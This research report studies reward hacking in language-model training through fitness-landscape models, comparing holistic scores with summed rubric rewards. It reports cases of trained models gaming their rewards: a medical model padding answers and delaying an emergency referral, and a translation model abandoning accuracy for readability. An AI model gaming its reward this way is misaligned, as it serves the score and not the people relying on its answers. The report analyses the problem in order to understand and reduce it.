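# Which parts of a reward get hacked when a policy improves by small steps: an account from fitness landscapes

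## The question and the terms it needs

Reward hacking occurs when a machine learning system raises its training score without doing what its designers wanted. It belongs to reinforcement learning, in which a program (the policy) tries things, receives a number for each attempt (the reward) and shifts towards whatever earned more. Designers can seldom write down everything they want, so the reward is a stand-in. It usually combines several qualities, such as whether an answer is correct, complete, clear and perhaps polite, and training often improves some of these but not others. Evolutionary biologists have long used fitness landscapes to study a related problem, namely which improvements a process can find if it makes one small change at a time. The question here is which parts of its reward a policy will exploit when it improves by small steps, and whether it matters if the reward is one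 score for the whole output or a total of scores for the parts.

Medical advice supplies a concrete case. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a language model learns to answer health questions while a second model, the judge, checks each answer against a list of criteria known as a rubric. Each criterion carries a weight, negative for things the answer should avoid, and the reward is the weighted total:

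R = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₘsₘ) / (sum of the positive weights)

Here sᵢ is 1 if the judge finds criterion i in the answer and 0 if not, and the result stays between 0 and 1. Under this formula, a correct decision about how urgently the patient needs care can add as much to the reward as a reminder to drink water. The decision takes clinical reasoning that the model can't reliably do, but the model can easily add the reminder. One answer from a model trained this way advises calling 911 only after 2,165 characters. Another, to a parent who writes only that their baby has a fever, is about 10,900 characters long and fails both criteria that physicians wrote for the case. One of those criteria requires that the referral not get lost in verbose text.

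### Proxy rewards and what they stand for

The true objective is what the designers want the policy to achieve, here good medical advice. The proxy reward is the measurable score that training raises instead, here the checklist total. A reward dimension is one component of a reward, such as correctness, coverage or tone. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) write r\*(x, y) for the true objective, given a prompt x and an output y, and r̃(x, y) for the proxy. They say a proxy goes wrong wherever it ranks outputs differently from the true objective. Reward hacking is then raising the proxy in a way that does not serve the true objective, or harms it.

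Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the idea its first formal definition. Write J₁(π) for the total reward that a policy π can expect under one reward function, and J₂(π) for its total under another. The two reward functions are *hackable*, relative to an environment and a set of policies Π, if Π contains two policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

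Two rewards are hackable if some change of policy raises one and lowers the other, and unhackable if no such change exists. The definition is symmetric, so either reward can be the proxy. It is narrower than ordinary usage in one respect, because a change that raises one reward and leaves the other the same does not count. Most people would call it reward hacking if padding raised a checklist score and left the patient neither better nor worse off, but this would not make the pair hackable.

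Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a cleaning robot that chooses which of three rooms to clean. The attic, bedroom and kitchen matter equally, so the true rewards are (1, 1, 1). A proxy of (1, 1, 0), which ignores the kitchen, is unhackable because no switch from one choice of rooms to another raises the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. A proxy of (1, 0, 0) is hackable because it gives more reward for cleaning only the attic than for cleaning the other two rooms. Both proxies are plain sums that leave something out, so neither property alone determines whether a proxy is hackable.

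Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all policies, including those that act at random, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if one of them is constant or the two rank every policy alike. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, consider this standard too restrictive to be useful and start instead from a base policy, an existing pattern of behaviour. They define a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true one across the situations and actions that the base policy produces, as average car speed does with short commutes under ordinary human driving. Hacking occurs when optimising the proxy gives a lower true reward than the base policy does. This definition rules out silly cases, such as a "proxy" that is the true reward with its sign reversed, and it suits language models, whose training always starts from an existing model. The medical policy also counts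 as hacking by this test if the physicians' criteria stand for the true objective, because its answers met them less often than the untrained model's did.

Neither definition concerns the route from one policy to another, and Skalse and colleagues deliberately assume nothing about it. The robot example shows why the route matters, though this extension is an inference, not theirs. If the proxy still rewards only cleaning the attic, and the robot changes its plan one room at a time, keeping a change only if the proxy rises, then the only change it will keep is adding the attic. That also helps the owner, whatever the other rooms are worth, so this search never hacks the pair even though the pair is hackable. If instead the battery lasts for only one room, each change swaps one room for another. A robot that was cleaning the kitchen will then switch to the attic, which raises the proxy but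 leaves the owner worse off if the kitchen matters three times as much as the attic.

A long medical answer looks more like the second robot, because a reader has limited attention and every reminder leaves less of it for the sentence about calling an ambulance.

### Small steps on a landscape

Local search improves a candidate by making small changes and keeping each one if it raises the score. For example, an editor might change one sentence at a time and never accept a worse draft. A candidate's neighbourhood is the set of candidates one step away, which depends on what we choose to count as a small step. For the editor, it is all the drafts that differ from the current one by a single sentence.

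A fitness landscape consists of a set of candidates, a rule saying which are neighbours, and a value for each candidate. In biology, the candidates are genotypes, neighbours differ by one mutation, and the value is reproductive success. For a written answer, the value could be the judge's score. *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (Srivastava, Bank and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "adaptive walk" for a series of single steps, each to a fitter neighbour. The walk ends at a local peak, a candidate with no better neighbour, which may not be the best candidate overall. Training a language model changes numerical parameters rather than sentences, so the comparison with a walk is an idealisation.

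Epistasis is interaction between changes: the effect of one depends on which others are present. Stating a dose, for example, is worth more once the answer has named the drug. For two parts with versions a or A and b or B, Kaznatcheev (2013), in *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes*, writes the absence of epistasis as

f(AB) − f(aB) = f(Ab) − f(ab),

so that switching a to A gains the same amount beside either version of the other part. Sign epistasis is the stronger case, in which a change that helps in one setting harms in another. "See your doctor tomorrow" improves an answer that contains no other advice and damages one that already says to call an ambulance now.

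A count in *Epistasis and Adaptation on Fitness Landscapes* (Bank, 2022) shows how much it matters whether parts interact. Ten parts with two versions each make 1,024 combinations. Ten measurements are enough to predict the value of every combination if the parts do not interact, but all 1,024 are needed if each combination has its own random value.

Ruggedness is how irregular a landscape is. Researchers measure it, for example, by the number of peaks or by how quickly the values of points become unrelated as the distance between them grows. A landscape without sign epistasis is smooth and, as Kaznatcheev notes, has a single peak that every uphill walk reaches. On a landscape with many peaks, local search tends to stop at one that isn't the highest. *Human search in a fitness landscape* (2019) compares this to climbing in fog.

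### Three distinctions that are easy to run together

People who compare "one overall score" with "a checklist" often have several contrasts in mind at once.

A judge can evaluate an output as a whole or in parts. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes holistic scoring, which gives one overall judgment, from analytic scoring, which rates several qualities separately, and from atomic scoring, which reduces each criterion to a yes-or-no question. A holistic reward is therefore a single score for the whole output.

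Rewards built from separately stated criteria also differ in how they combine the verdicts. An additive reward is a weighted sum, so a gain on one criterion can offset a loss on another. A policy earns a conjunctive reward only when it satisfies several criteria together. A reward can mix the two by summing over groups of criteria, where all the criteria within a group must hold together.

The contrast between smooth and rugged concerns how small changes to an answer affect its reward. A toy example shows how this contrast differs from the other two. Suppose an answer can contain a referral, a list of warning signs, both or neither. Each takes one sentence, and a step adds or removes one sentence.

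| The answer contains | Sum of two checks | Pays only for both | Pays only for both, minus 0.3 per sentence | One overall score from a judge that likes length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Referral only | 1 | 0 | −0.3 | 1 |
| Warning signs only | 1 | 0 | −0.3 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 2 | 1.4 | 2 |

Under the sum, adding a missing sentence always raises the score. The plain joint condition has no valley, but if a policy starts with neither sentence, adding just one doesn't change the score. A small length penalty turns this flat stretch into a valley between two peaks, "both" and "neither", so a search that starts at "neither" and accepts only improvements stays there. The last column, for a holistic reward, has the same numbers as the sum, so a search procedure that uses only the numbers could not distinguish the two.

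The last column is crude, but learned rewards behave somewhat like it. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, trained ordinary reward models, which assign one number to a whole answer, and then fitted a small network to predict that number from the answer's length alone. The fitted curve rose almost in a straight line for short answers, flattened for longer ones and in some cases dipped slightly for the longest. A holistic score can therefore have a long, even slope in one direction that a small-step search can follow. But the curve is an average over many answers, and a small network tends to produce a smooth curve anyway, so there may still be bumps when a single answer grows by a sentence. The same reward may also be rugged in other directions, such as the correctness of an argument, where changing one step can ruin everything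 after it.

In the NK model, a family of random landscapes from theoretical biology, the value is a sum of contributions. Each contribution depends on several parts, as *Universality classes of interaction structures for NK fitness landscapes* (2017) explains, so the landscape can be very rugged. Similarly, a checklist total is smooth only to the extent that an edit that satisfies one criterion doesn't affect the others. Chen and colleagues include independent criteria in their definition of a rubric, but criteria that a judge can check independently may still interact in the text, since one sentence can satisfy two of them, or satisfy one and violate another.

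### The hypothesis and its opposite

The hypothesis under test is that, when a policy improves by small steps, holistic rewards are more open to shortcuts than rewards that score the parts separately.

Wang and colleagues give the main reason to expect this. A single score compresses the many sides of human aims, so very different outputs receive the same number. A flawed evaluator may rate a valid proof and a fabricated one equally. The score still reflects some surface features, such as length or deferential formatting, because they correlated with quality in the data. These features are easier to produce than quality, so optimisation drifts towards them. Separate criteria should leave less room for this. If the judge has to say whether the answer names the right drug, a confident tone should help less. Chen and colleagues make a similar case for decomposition, and cite evidence that checklists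 of separately verifiable items outperform single-number reward models.

But the compression argument has a weak point, because a checklist total is also a single number and also gives very different answers the same score. An answer with the triage decision and no reminders can tie with one that has a reminder and no decision. Splitting the judgment into separate items makes each verdict easier to check, but adding up the verdicts loses the information about which items passed.

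The opposite hypothesis is that decomposed rewards, when they are sums, are more open to shortcuts under small-step search. A sum gives a fixed reward for each part, whatever the rest of the output looks like, so the policy can always add the easiest part next. Srivastava and colleagues note that an additive landscape has one peak and that every step towards it goes up. This helps if the peak is the answer the designers wanted, but if the peak is a padded answer containing every item on the list, the same steps lead the policy to that answer instead. A judge of the whole answer can at least mark such an answer down for burying the decision. According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), each component that designers add to shape a reward also gives the policy something new to exploit. The same work describes a finding that summing the rewards for individual reasoning steps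 was a main cause of hacking, and that taking the minimum of the future rewards reduced it substantially.

Ruggedness complicates both positions. A rugged reward may protect against a shortcut because small steps never reach it, but the same obstacles can keep the policy from making real improvements. The two sides disagree about where the easy slopes are. A holistic judge whose scores rise sharply with length or flattery creates one long slope that has little to do with quality, while a checklist with many easily satisfied items creates many short ones.

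No published experiment appears to test the hypothesis directly. A direct test would train the same policy on the same criteria, once with a single score and once with a sum, measure how rugged each reward is around the starting policy, and count the shortcuts the policy learns. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* and the *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), on a medical model from the company NAVER, come close because each compares summed scoring with whole-answer scoring of the same rubric. The results of both favour the opposite hypothesis; in the NAVER experiment, the summed reward led to final answers about twice as long. But neither measured a landscape, and in both the judge that gave the single score was still given the checklist, which is much more guidance than an ordinary holistic reward model gets.

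Because that test is missing, this report relies on four other kinds of evidence. Landscape theory gives exact results about small-step search, but on landscapes that were not designed as rewards. Simulations of organisations and of several learning agents compare agents rewarded for their own part with agents rewarded for the joint result. Experiments on language models vary how the scores combine, usually using another model's judgment in place of the true objective. Some researchers take measurements before training, from the reward itself or from samples of the starting policy, and then check whether these predict the hacking that follows.

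## How interaction between parts makes a landscape rugged

In the NK model, N is the number of parts, and K is the number of other parts that influence each part's contribution to fitness. Researchers can vary K to set the amount of interaction, then work out the number of peaks, the length of uphill walks and the height of the peaks those walks reach. Stuart Kauffman and Edward Weinberger published the model in 1989 and applied it to the maturation of the immune response.

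### Building a landscape from random tables

Defoin Platel, Verel and colleagues (2007), in *From Royal Road To Epistatic Road For Variable Length Evolution Algorithm*, give a compact definition. A candidate is a string of N parts, each either 0 or 1. Every part has K partners among the other parts, and a table with one row for each combination of its own state and theirs, which makes 2^(K+1) rows. Each row holds a random number between 0 and 1. The number in the row that matches the candidate is the part's contribution, fᵢ, and the candidate's value is the average contribution:

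F = (f₁ + f₂ + … + f_N) / N

A part's partners can be its nearest neighbours on a ring or parts chosen at random. The model uses random numbers in place of details that nobody can measure, so most results about it are averages over many draws, and any one landscape can differ from them.

A small case shows how it works. Take N = 3 and K = 1, and let part 1 depend on part 2, part 2 on part 3, and part 3 on part 1. Suppose the draws come out like this:

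| Own state, partner's state | Part 1 (partner: part 2) | Part 2 (partner: part 3) | Part 3 (partner: part 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 0, 1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 1, 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 1, 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

For the candidate 011, part 1 is 0 and its partner is 1, which gives 0.3. Part 2 and its partner are both 1, which gives 0.8. Part 3 is 1 and its partner is 0, which gives 0.4. The average is 0.5. The same procedure gives all eight values:

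| Candidate | 000 | 100 | 010 | 001 | 110 | 101 | 011 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

This landscape has two peaks. The best candidate is 111, but 000 is also a peak because its three neighbours (100, 010 and 001) are all worse. A search that starts at 001 can reach either peak. Switching part 2 on leads to 011 and then to 111, while switching part 3 off leads to 000, where the search stops with a value of 0.5. Both first steps raise the value by 0.1, so the search can't tell from the score which one leads to the better peak.

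### No interaction and complete interaction

If K = 0, each part's table has only two rows and its better state doesn't depend on the other parts, so the landscape has a single peak. About half the parts of a random candidate are already in their better state, so a walk reaches the peak in N/2 steps on average. A search that tries parts at random wastes a growing share of its trials on parts already in their better state. Drossel shows in *Biological Evolution and Statistical Physics* that the remaining distance to the peak therefore shrinks exponentially with the number of trials.

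If K = N − 1, every part is a partner of every other. Changing one part moves all N tables to a new row, so the new value is unrelated to the old one. Biologists call this a house-of-cards landscape, after a remark by John Kingman, because a single change destroys whatever earlier changes built up. A candidate on it is a peak if it beats its N neighbours. All N + 1 values are independent draws, each equally likely to be the largest, so the chance is 1/(N + 1). Since there are 2^N candidates, the expected number of peaks is

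2^N / (N + 1),

which comes to 2 for three parts, 93 for ten and almost 50,000 for twenty.

Pahujani and Krug (2025), in *Complexity and accessibility of random landscapes*, use these formulas to settle a dispute between Sewall Wright and Ronald Fisher. Wright, who introduced fitness landscapes in 1932, expected evolving populations to face many peaks. Fisher objected that a candidate with many neighbours is unlikely to be fitter than all of them. Both were right about house-of-cards landscapes, because as N grows, the share of candidates that are peaks falls towards zero while the number of peaks grows without limit.

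Walks on such a landscape are short. Drossel's simple argument is that each step halves, on average, the number of candidates that are still better, so the length of the walk grows as log₂ N. Hwang and colleagues, in *Universality classes of interaction structures for NK fitness landscapes*, list ln N as the leading term for a walk that picks an improving neighbour at random. This is somewhat shorter than log₂ N because each step multiplies the share of better candidates by a random fraction, and multiplying by random fractions that average one half shrinks a number faster than repeated halving. For a thousand parts, ln N is about 7 steps, compared with 500 without interaction. The length also depends on which improvement the search chooses. A walk that always takes the best neighbour lasts only about 1.7 steps on average, however large N is, while one that always takes the smallest available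 improvement lasts about N/2.

### How quickly values become unrelated

Between the extremes, a candidate's value carries some information about its neighbours' values, and the one-step correlation measures how much. Changing one part gives a new number to its own contribution and to the contribution of each part that has it as a partner. There are N × K partnerships among N parts, so a change affects K other contributions on average. This means that, on average, K + 1 contributions change and N − K − 1 stay the same.

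Write σ² for the variance of one table entry. The value of a candidate is an average of N independent entries, so its variance is σ²/N. The old and new values share N − K − 1 entries, so their covariance is (N − K − 1)σ²/N². Dividing the covariance by the variance gives

one-step correlation = 1 − (K + 1)/N.

After s random steps, according to Defoin Platel and colleagues, the correlation is this number raised to the power s.

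The one-step correlation can be misleading as a measure of ruggedness. It is 0.9 both for a landscape of ten parts without interaction and for one of a hundred parts with K = 9, but the first has one peak and the second typically has more than a trillion.

Comparing effects works better than comparing values. Ghafari, Castro Cabrera and colleagues (2026), in *Epistatic strength, modularity, and locus heterogeneity shape the number of local optima*, use a quantity γ, the correlation between the effect of a change and the effect of the same change after some other part has switched. Without epistasis γ is 1, and on a house-of-cards landscape it is 0. For the NK model it works out as

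γ = 1 − K/(N − 1),

because each contribution that a change affects also involves K of the other N − 1 parts, so switching one of those others redraws it with probability K/(N − 1). The ten-part landscape now has γ = 1, and the hundred-part landscape has γ ≈ 0.91. In measured biological landscapes of three or four parts, Ghafari and colleagues found that local measures of this kind accounted for 35 to 61 percent of the variation in the number of peaks, compared with 18 to 38 percent for measures of overall departure from additivity.

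A landscape can also have a high correlation because much of it is flat. Defoin Platel and colleagues built a variant of the model on strings of varying length, in which a part counts as present only if the string contains an unbroken run of its letter. This is a little like a conjunctive reward, which gives no credit for meeting only half of its conditions. With eight parts and K = 4, 86 percent of the strings one edit away had the same value as the original when the required run was two letters long, and 99 percent did when it was four. The correlation stayed high even as raising K added peaks, and walks often stopped on a flat stretch where no single edit helped.

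### The complexity catastrophe

Interaction affects the height of peaks as well as their number. On a house-of-cards landscape, a candidate's value is the average of N unrelated random numbers, and by the central limit theorem such averages crowd around 1/2 as N grows. Their variance is 1/(12N). A typical peak is the best of N + 1 such averages, and Drossel puts its advantage over a random candidate at about

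√( ln(N + 1) / (6N) ).

This is roughly 0.09 for a hundred parts and 0.03 for a thousand. Without interaction, each part takes the better of two random numbers, which averages about 0.67, so the peak stays near that value however many parts there are. Kauffman named the decline that comes with interaction the complexity catastrophe. As conflicting demands multiply, the compromises a walk can reach become hardly better than a random candidate.

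The catastrophe depends on K more than on N. Defoin Platel and colleagues give an approximation for the average height of the peaks when K is large:

μ + σ √( 2 ln(K + 1) / (K + 1) ),

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of a table entry. N does not appear in it. With K = 100 the peaks average about 0.59, whether the landscape has a thousand parts or a million. A system can therefore grow without its peaks sinking, provided that each part keeps only a few partners. If K grows in proportion to N, the peaks sink towards the average.

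The decline affects the peaks that walks usually reach, but not the best peak. On a house-of-cards landscape, the highest peak is the best of 2^N independent values. For large N its height is about 0.8, well above the 0.67 of the smooth landscape, but small steps almost never find candidates that good.

A moderate amount of interaction can help populations reach higher fitness. Østman (2013), in *Effects of Epistasis and Pleiotropy on Fitness Landscapes*, simulated populations of 5,000 organisms with 20 parts each, starting from low fitness. As K increased, the populations accumulated fewer changes, but the fitness they reached rose until K was about 5 and then fell. One reason is that a part with partners has more rows in its table, and so more chances of a high number. Østman also points to pleiotropy, in which one change affects several contributions at once, making individual changes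 larger. In the NK model, K controls both epistasis and pleiotropy, so the simulation cannot separate their effects.

The result does not carry over directly to strict uphill search. Østman's populations could pass through worse states on the way to better ones, and did so often enough to cross valleys that would have stopped an adaptive walk. Fitness in his model was also a geometric mean of the contributions, which a single bad part lowers more than it lowers the usual average. But comparing K = 0 with larger K does show that a search can end higher on a rugged landscape than on a smooth one.

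### Reciprocal sign epistasis and why peaks need it

Sign epistasis is reciprocal when each of two changes turns the other from helpful to harmful, or the reverse. Parts 1 and 2 in the three-part example interact this way when part 3 is off. The value is 0.5 with neither part on, 0.2 with only part 1 on, 0.3 with only part 2 on and 0.4 with both on. Switching on either part lowers the value if the other is off and raises it if the other is on.

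With part 3 on, switching on part 1 still hurts if part 2 is off (0.4 to 0.3) and helps if part 2 is on (0.5 to 0.8). But switching on part 2 now helps whether part 1 is on or off, so only part 1's effect shows sign epistasis.

A landscape can have more than one peak only if it contains reciprocal sign epistasis. Two peaks can't be neighbours, since each would have to be higher than the other. If there are only two parts, the peaks must therefore sit at opposite corners of a square, and both single changes lead down from each peak, which is reciprocal sign epistasis. Ghafari and colleagues cite proofs that, for any number of parts, a landscape with P peaks must contain at least P − 1 such squares.

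The converse fails, as changing one number in the example shows. If the entry for part 3 in the row "1, 0" rises from 0.4 to 1.0, the value of 001 becomes 0.6 and that of 011 becomes 0.7, while the others stay the same. Parts 1 and 2 still block each other when part 3 is off, but 000 is no longer a peak, because a search can switch on part 3 first. It can then climb from 000 through 001 and 011 to 111, now the only peak, with values of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8.

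If two parts block each other whatever the rest of the candidate looks like, an uphill walk has no detour around them. Hwang and colleagues call this global reciprocal sign epistasis. A single such pair puts a quarter of all candidates out of reach of an uphill walk, wherever the walk starts. If K stays fixed and N grows, such a pair becomes almost certain under the usual arrangements of partners, so uphill paths between opposite candidates disappear. The proof holds in the limit of large N and is little guide to landscapes of moderate size. In simulations with the larger values of K, these pairs were so rare that reaching the best peak seemed to become easier as N grew.

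### The arrangement of the interactions

Researchers long believed that N and K alone determined how many peaks an NK landscape has. Hwang and colleagues show that it also matters which parts interact. Their formulas give the following expected numbers of peaks for 20 parts with K = 4:

| Arrangement | Expected number of peaks |
|---|---|
| Four separate blocks of five parts | about 810 |
| Interactions spread evenly over every set of five parts | about 420 |
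| A star, in which four central parts influence every contribution | at most 16 |

In the block arrangement, each block is a small house-of-cards landscape with 2⁵/6 ≈ 5.3 peaks on average. Any combination of block peaks is a peak of the whole landscape, so the blocks' peak counts multiply. In the star, once the four central parts are fixed, every other part has a best state of its own, so there is at most one peak for each of the 2⁴ = 16 settings of the central parts. Randomly chosen partners give results close to the even spread, while neighbours on a ring behave more like blocks when K is large. Walks are shortest on blocks and longest with random partners.

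All three landscapes in the table have the same one-step correlation, 0.75, and the same average γ, yet one has fifty times as many peaks as another. Measuring these statistics for a real reward would therefore not be enough to determine how many peaks it has.

Ghafari and colleagues reach similar conclusions for a broader class of landscapes. They write that clustering interactions into blocks raises the number of peaks slightly, while confining the interactions to a small subset of the parts reduces it drastically. The increase from blocks is slight only on a logarithmic scale. With 100 parts and K = 4, blocks give about 350 trillion peaks, more than forty times the roughly 8 trillion from an even spread. Confining the interactions has a much larger effect, because parts that don't interact have one best state each and add no peaks. Biological data do not yet show which arrangement is typical.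 The measured landscapes that Ghafari and colleagues examined have three to five parts, and the predictions for blocks and for an even spread fit them about equally well.

A checklist reward might resemble the star. Whether an answer treats a case as an emergency changes the value of nearly every other sentence, while reminders to rest and to drink water hardly affect each other's value. If so, the reward would have few peaks despite its many interactions, and the peak a policy reaches would depend mostly on a few central choices. This is an inference from the theory, and nobody appears to have mapped a checklist reward this way.

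### How long it can take to reach any peak

The number of peaks in a landscape does not measure how long local search takes to reach one. *All ascents exponential from valued constraint graphs of pathwidth three* (2026) distinguishes two ways local search can fail. It can stop at a peak that is not the highest, or it can take exponentially long to reach any peak, even if there is only one.

Computer scientists study this second failure through a class of problems called PLS, for polynomial local search, which Johnson, Papadimitriou and Yannakakis introduced in 1988. Finding a single local peak is among the hardest problems in the class, even if parts interact only in pairs. A fast method that worked on all such landscapes would solve every problem in PLS quickly, and most researchers think no such method exists. The result applies to every kind of algorithm, including those that don't climb.

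Uphill search can be proved slow on some landscapes without relying on any unproved assumption. *Representing fitness landscapes by valued constraints to understand the complexity of local search* (2019) describes known landscapes on which, from some starting points, every uphill path to a peak is exponentially long. Even when a short path exists, the search may not take it. *When is local search both effective and efficient?* (2024) therefore distinguishes whether a short climb exists from every starting point from whether a given search method is fast.

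The pattern of interactions also strongly affects how many steps a climb takes. If parts interact in pairs and the pairs form a tree, with no loops, the 2019 work proves that the number of uphill steps grows at most with the square of the number of parts. A slightly more tangled graph can lose this guarantee. Pathwidth measures how far a graph is from a simple chain, and some landscapes with graphs of pathwidth three have a starting point from which every ascent is exponentially long. *Vertex cover number of valued constraints is a structural parameter for efficient local search* (2026) studies a different property, the size of the smallest set of parts that touches every interaction. The central parts of a star form such a set, so hubs may shorten climbs as well as reduce the number of peaks.

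These are worst-case results for landscapes deliberately constructed to be slow to climb. On random NK landscapes with fixed K, the length of a walk grows only in proportion to N. We don't know whether a reward for language models is closer to the random case or the worst case.

### Rugged landscapes that are easy to climb

Good peaks can be easy to reach even when a landscape has many peaks. Pahujani and Krug describe a class of landscapes, called submodular, that can have many peaks and in which changes have diminishing returns, meaning that the gain from a change never grows as a candidate accumulates other changes. In these landscapes, an uphill walk can reach each peak from any candidate that has some of that peak's changes and no others, adding the missing changes in any order.

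When changes have diminishing returns, every step from a partial version of a peak towards that peak raises the value. Removing any one change from the peak lowers the value, so putting that change back raises it. Adding the same change when fewer of the others are present raises the value at least as much. By a similar argument, if a candidate contains all of the peak's changes and some extra ones, removing each extra change raises the value. With 20 possible changes, a peak that contains ten of them is therefore reachable from at least 2,046 other candidates.

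A score that depends on length has this form if its curve rises, flattens and then falls, always bending downwards. Each sentence adds length, and different selections of sentences with a total length near the ideal can all be peaks. A search can reach any of these peaks by adding the missing sentences one at a time, so small steps can easily lead to padding even when the reward is rugged.

Measured biological landscapes can also have many peaks and still be easy to climb. Transcription factors are proteins that regulate genes by attaching to DNA, and researchers can measure how strongly they regulate a gene through each variant of the attachment site. *The highly rugged yet navigable regulatory landscape of the bacterial transcription factor TetR* covers 17,765 variants, of which 2,092 are peaks. Only 58 of these peaks repress the gene more strongly than the natural site does. *The adaptive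 landscapes of three global Escherichia coli transcriptional regulators* reports between 2,154 and 2,453 peaks for each of three proteins, and only 3 to 8 percent of them outperform the natural site. Most of the peaks where an uphill walk could stop are therefore mediocre, but most walks don't necessarily stop at them, because walks can reach high peaks from many more starting points.

Pahujani and Krug cite a study of nine DNA positions in an *E. coli* gene under pressure from an antibiotic, which found a landscape that was both highly rugged and highly accessible. They contrast it with a study of the part of the coronavirus spike protein that binds to human cells. This part differs by 15 mutations between the original Wuhan strain and the Omicron BA.1 variant, and these mutations can occur in about 1.3 trillion orders. No order strengthened binding at every step. The coronavirus researchers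 concluded that Omicron spread because it evaded the immune system, so binding strength was the wrong proxy for fitness.

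## Which reward dimension a small step improves

A mutation that weakened Omicron's binding could still spread if it helped the virus escape antibodies enough to outweigh the weaker binding. Similarly, when a policy is trained on the total of several reward dimensions, a step that raises the total can lower some of them.

Extending the NK model to several reward dimensions shows which dimension contributes most of the gain. The calculation below follows from the model's definitions and is not a published result, although parts of it agree with published theorems.

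### The share of the first gain

In this model, each reward dimension has its own NK landscape on the same N parts, with its own random tables, K and weight w. The total reward is the weighted sum of the dimensions' scores. V is the variance of a dimension's score at a given candidate over random draws of the tables. It equals σ²/N, where σ² is again the variance of one table entry.

Now flip one part at random. On average, K + 1 of the dimension's N contributions swap their old table entry for a new one. The difference between two independent entries has variance 2σ², and each contribution counts for 1/N of the score. The flip therefore changes the weighted score by an amount with mean zero and variance

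w² × (K + 1) × 2σ²/N² = 2w²V(K + 1)/N.

*Universality classes of interaction structures for NK fitness landscapes* gives the matching formula for a particular part, in which the number of contributions that depend on that part replaces K + 1.

The search uses only the total change, and keeps the flip if that is positive. Suppose the dimensions are independent and their changes are roughly normal. Then, for a total change of any given size, each dimension supplies on average a fraction equal to its share of the variance. The same fraction must hold for the flips that the search accepts. The factor 2/N is common to all dimensions and cancels, which leaves

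expected share of the gain = w²V(K + 1) / (sum of w²V(K + 1) over all dimensions).

For example, let N = 20 and compare a smooth dimension with K = 0 to a rugged one with K = 9, where w²V is the same for both. The smooth dimension supplies 1/11 of the first accepted gain and the rugged one 10/11. About 40 percent of accepted flips lower the smooth dimension, while 10 percent lower the rugged one. Halving the rugged dimension's weight reduces its share from 91 to 71 percent, because the share depends on the square of the weight. To make the shares equal, a designer would have to divide the rugged dimension's original weight by √10, or about 3.2.

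The advantage of the rugged dimension depends on the steps being small. If a step flips d parts at once, the variance of the change is 2w²V(1 − ρ(d)), where ρ(d) is the correlation between candidates that differ in d parts. The exact formula for ρ(d) in *Universality classes* gives these shares for the same two dimensions:

| Parts changed in one step | Smooth dimension's share | Rugged dimension's share |
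|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 91% |
| 5 | 20% | 80% |
| 10 | 33% | 67% |
| 20 | 50% | 50% |

One flip redraws half of the rugged score, so further flips add little to its variance, while the smooth score keeps changing with every flip. Two answers that a language model samples for the same prompt usually differ in many places. If the comparison with flips holds at all, the lower rows are probably closer to this situation than the first row is.

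A theorem of the same form holds for GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a reinforcement learning method used to train language models. GRPO samples a group of answers to a prompt and makes those with a positive advantage more likely. An answer's advantage is its total reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) proved in *MO-GRPO* that, for large groups and uncorrelated rewards, the correlation between one reward and the advantage is σᵢ/σ, where σᵢ is the standard deviation of that reward across samples and σ is that of the total reward. The square of this correlation is the variance share derived above, calculated over samples instead of flips.

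Ichihara and colleagues also show what can happen when one reward has a large share of the influence. They trained a small Llama model to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. Readability rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. The model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually wrote only English, which scored 0.99 for readability in one example. When they rescaled the two rewards to equal variance, readability ended at 0.69 and accuracy at 0.66. But this rescaling would also give a worthless reward as much influence as a good one.

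### How later steps erase earlier gains

The K + 1 contributions that a flip redraws include some that earlier steps had improved. Call the amount by which a dimension's score exceeds its average the accumulated gain. New table entries are average in expectation, so a random flip erases, on average, a fraction

(K + 1)/N

of the accumulated gain. In the example this is 5 percent for the smooth dimension and 50 percent for the rugged one. If five more flips happen for reasons unrelated to either dimension, about 77 percent of the smooth gain survives, compared with 3 percent of the rugged gain.

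However, the search rejects flips that lower the total, which protects the rugged dimension to some extent. If a is (K + 1)/N and G is the accumulated gain in weighted units, then under the normal approximation a random flip changes the dimension by an amount with mean −aG and variance a(2 − a)w²V. The table below uses this distribution to include the effect of rejection for the same two dimensions, with the smooth one starting at its average.

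| Rugged dimension's starting score, in standard deviations above average | Chance that a random flip raises the total | Smooth dimension's share of an accepted gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 12% |
| 1 | 29% | 21% |
| 2 | 14% | 36% |
| 3 | 5% | 56% |

The first row gives 12 percent rather than 1/11 because a random start can also have a poor rugged score, which leaves more room for improvement. A typical peak of the rugged dimension alone is about three standard deviations high. At that height, only about one of the 20 possible flips still helps, and more than half of the expected gain comes from the smooth dimension.

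A search that starts from a random candidate mostly improves the rugged dimension at first, then gradually shifts to the smooth one as the rugged score rises. A trained language model doesn't start from a random candidate. If its answers are already fairly good on some rugged quality, such as the soundness of an argument, most small edits will damage that quality, and the accepted edits will tend to improve other qualities instead. This may be part of why training so often adds length and reminders, but it is an inference from a toy model.

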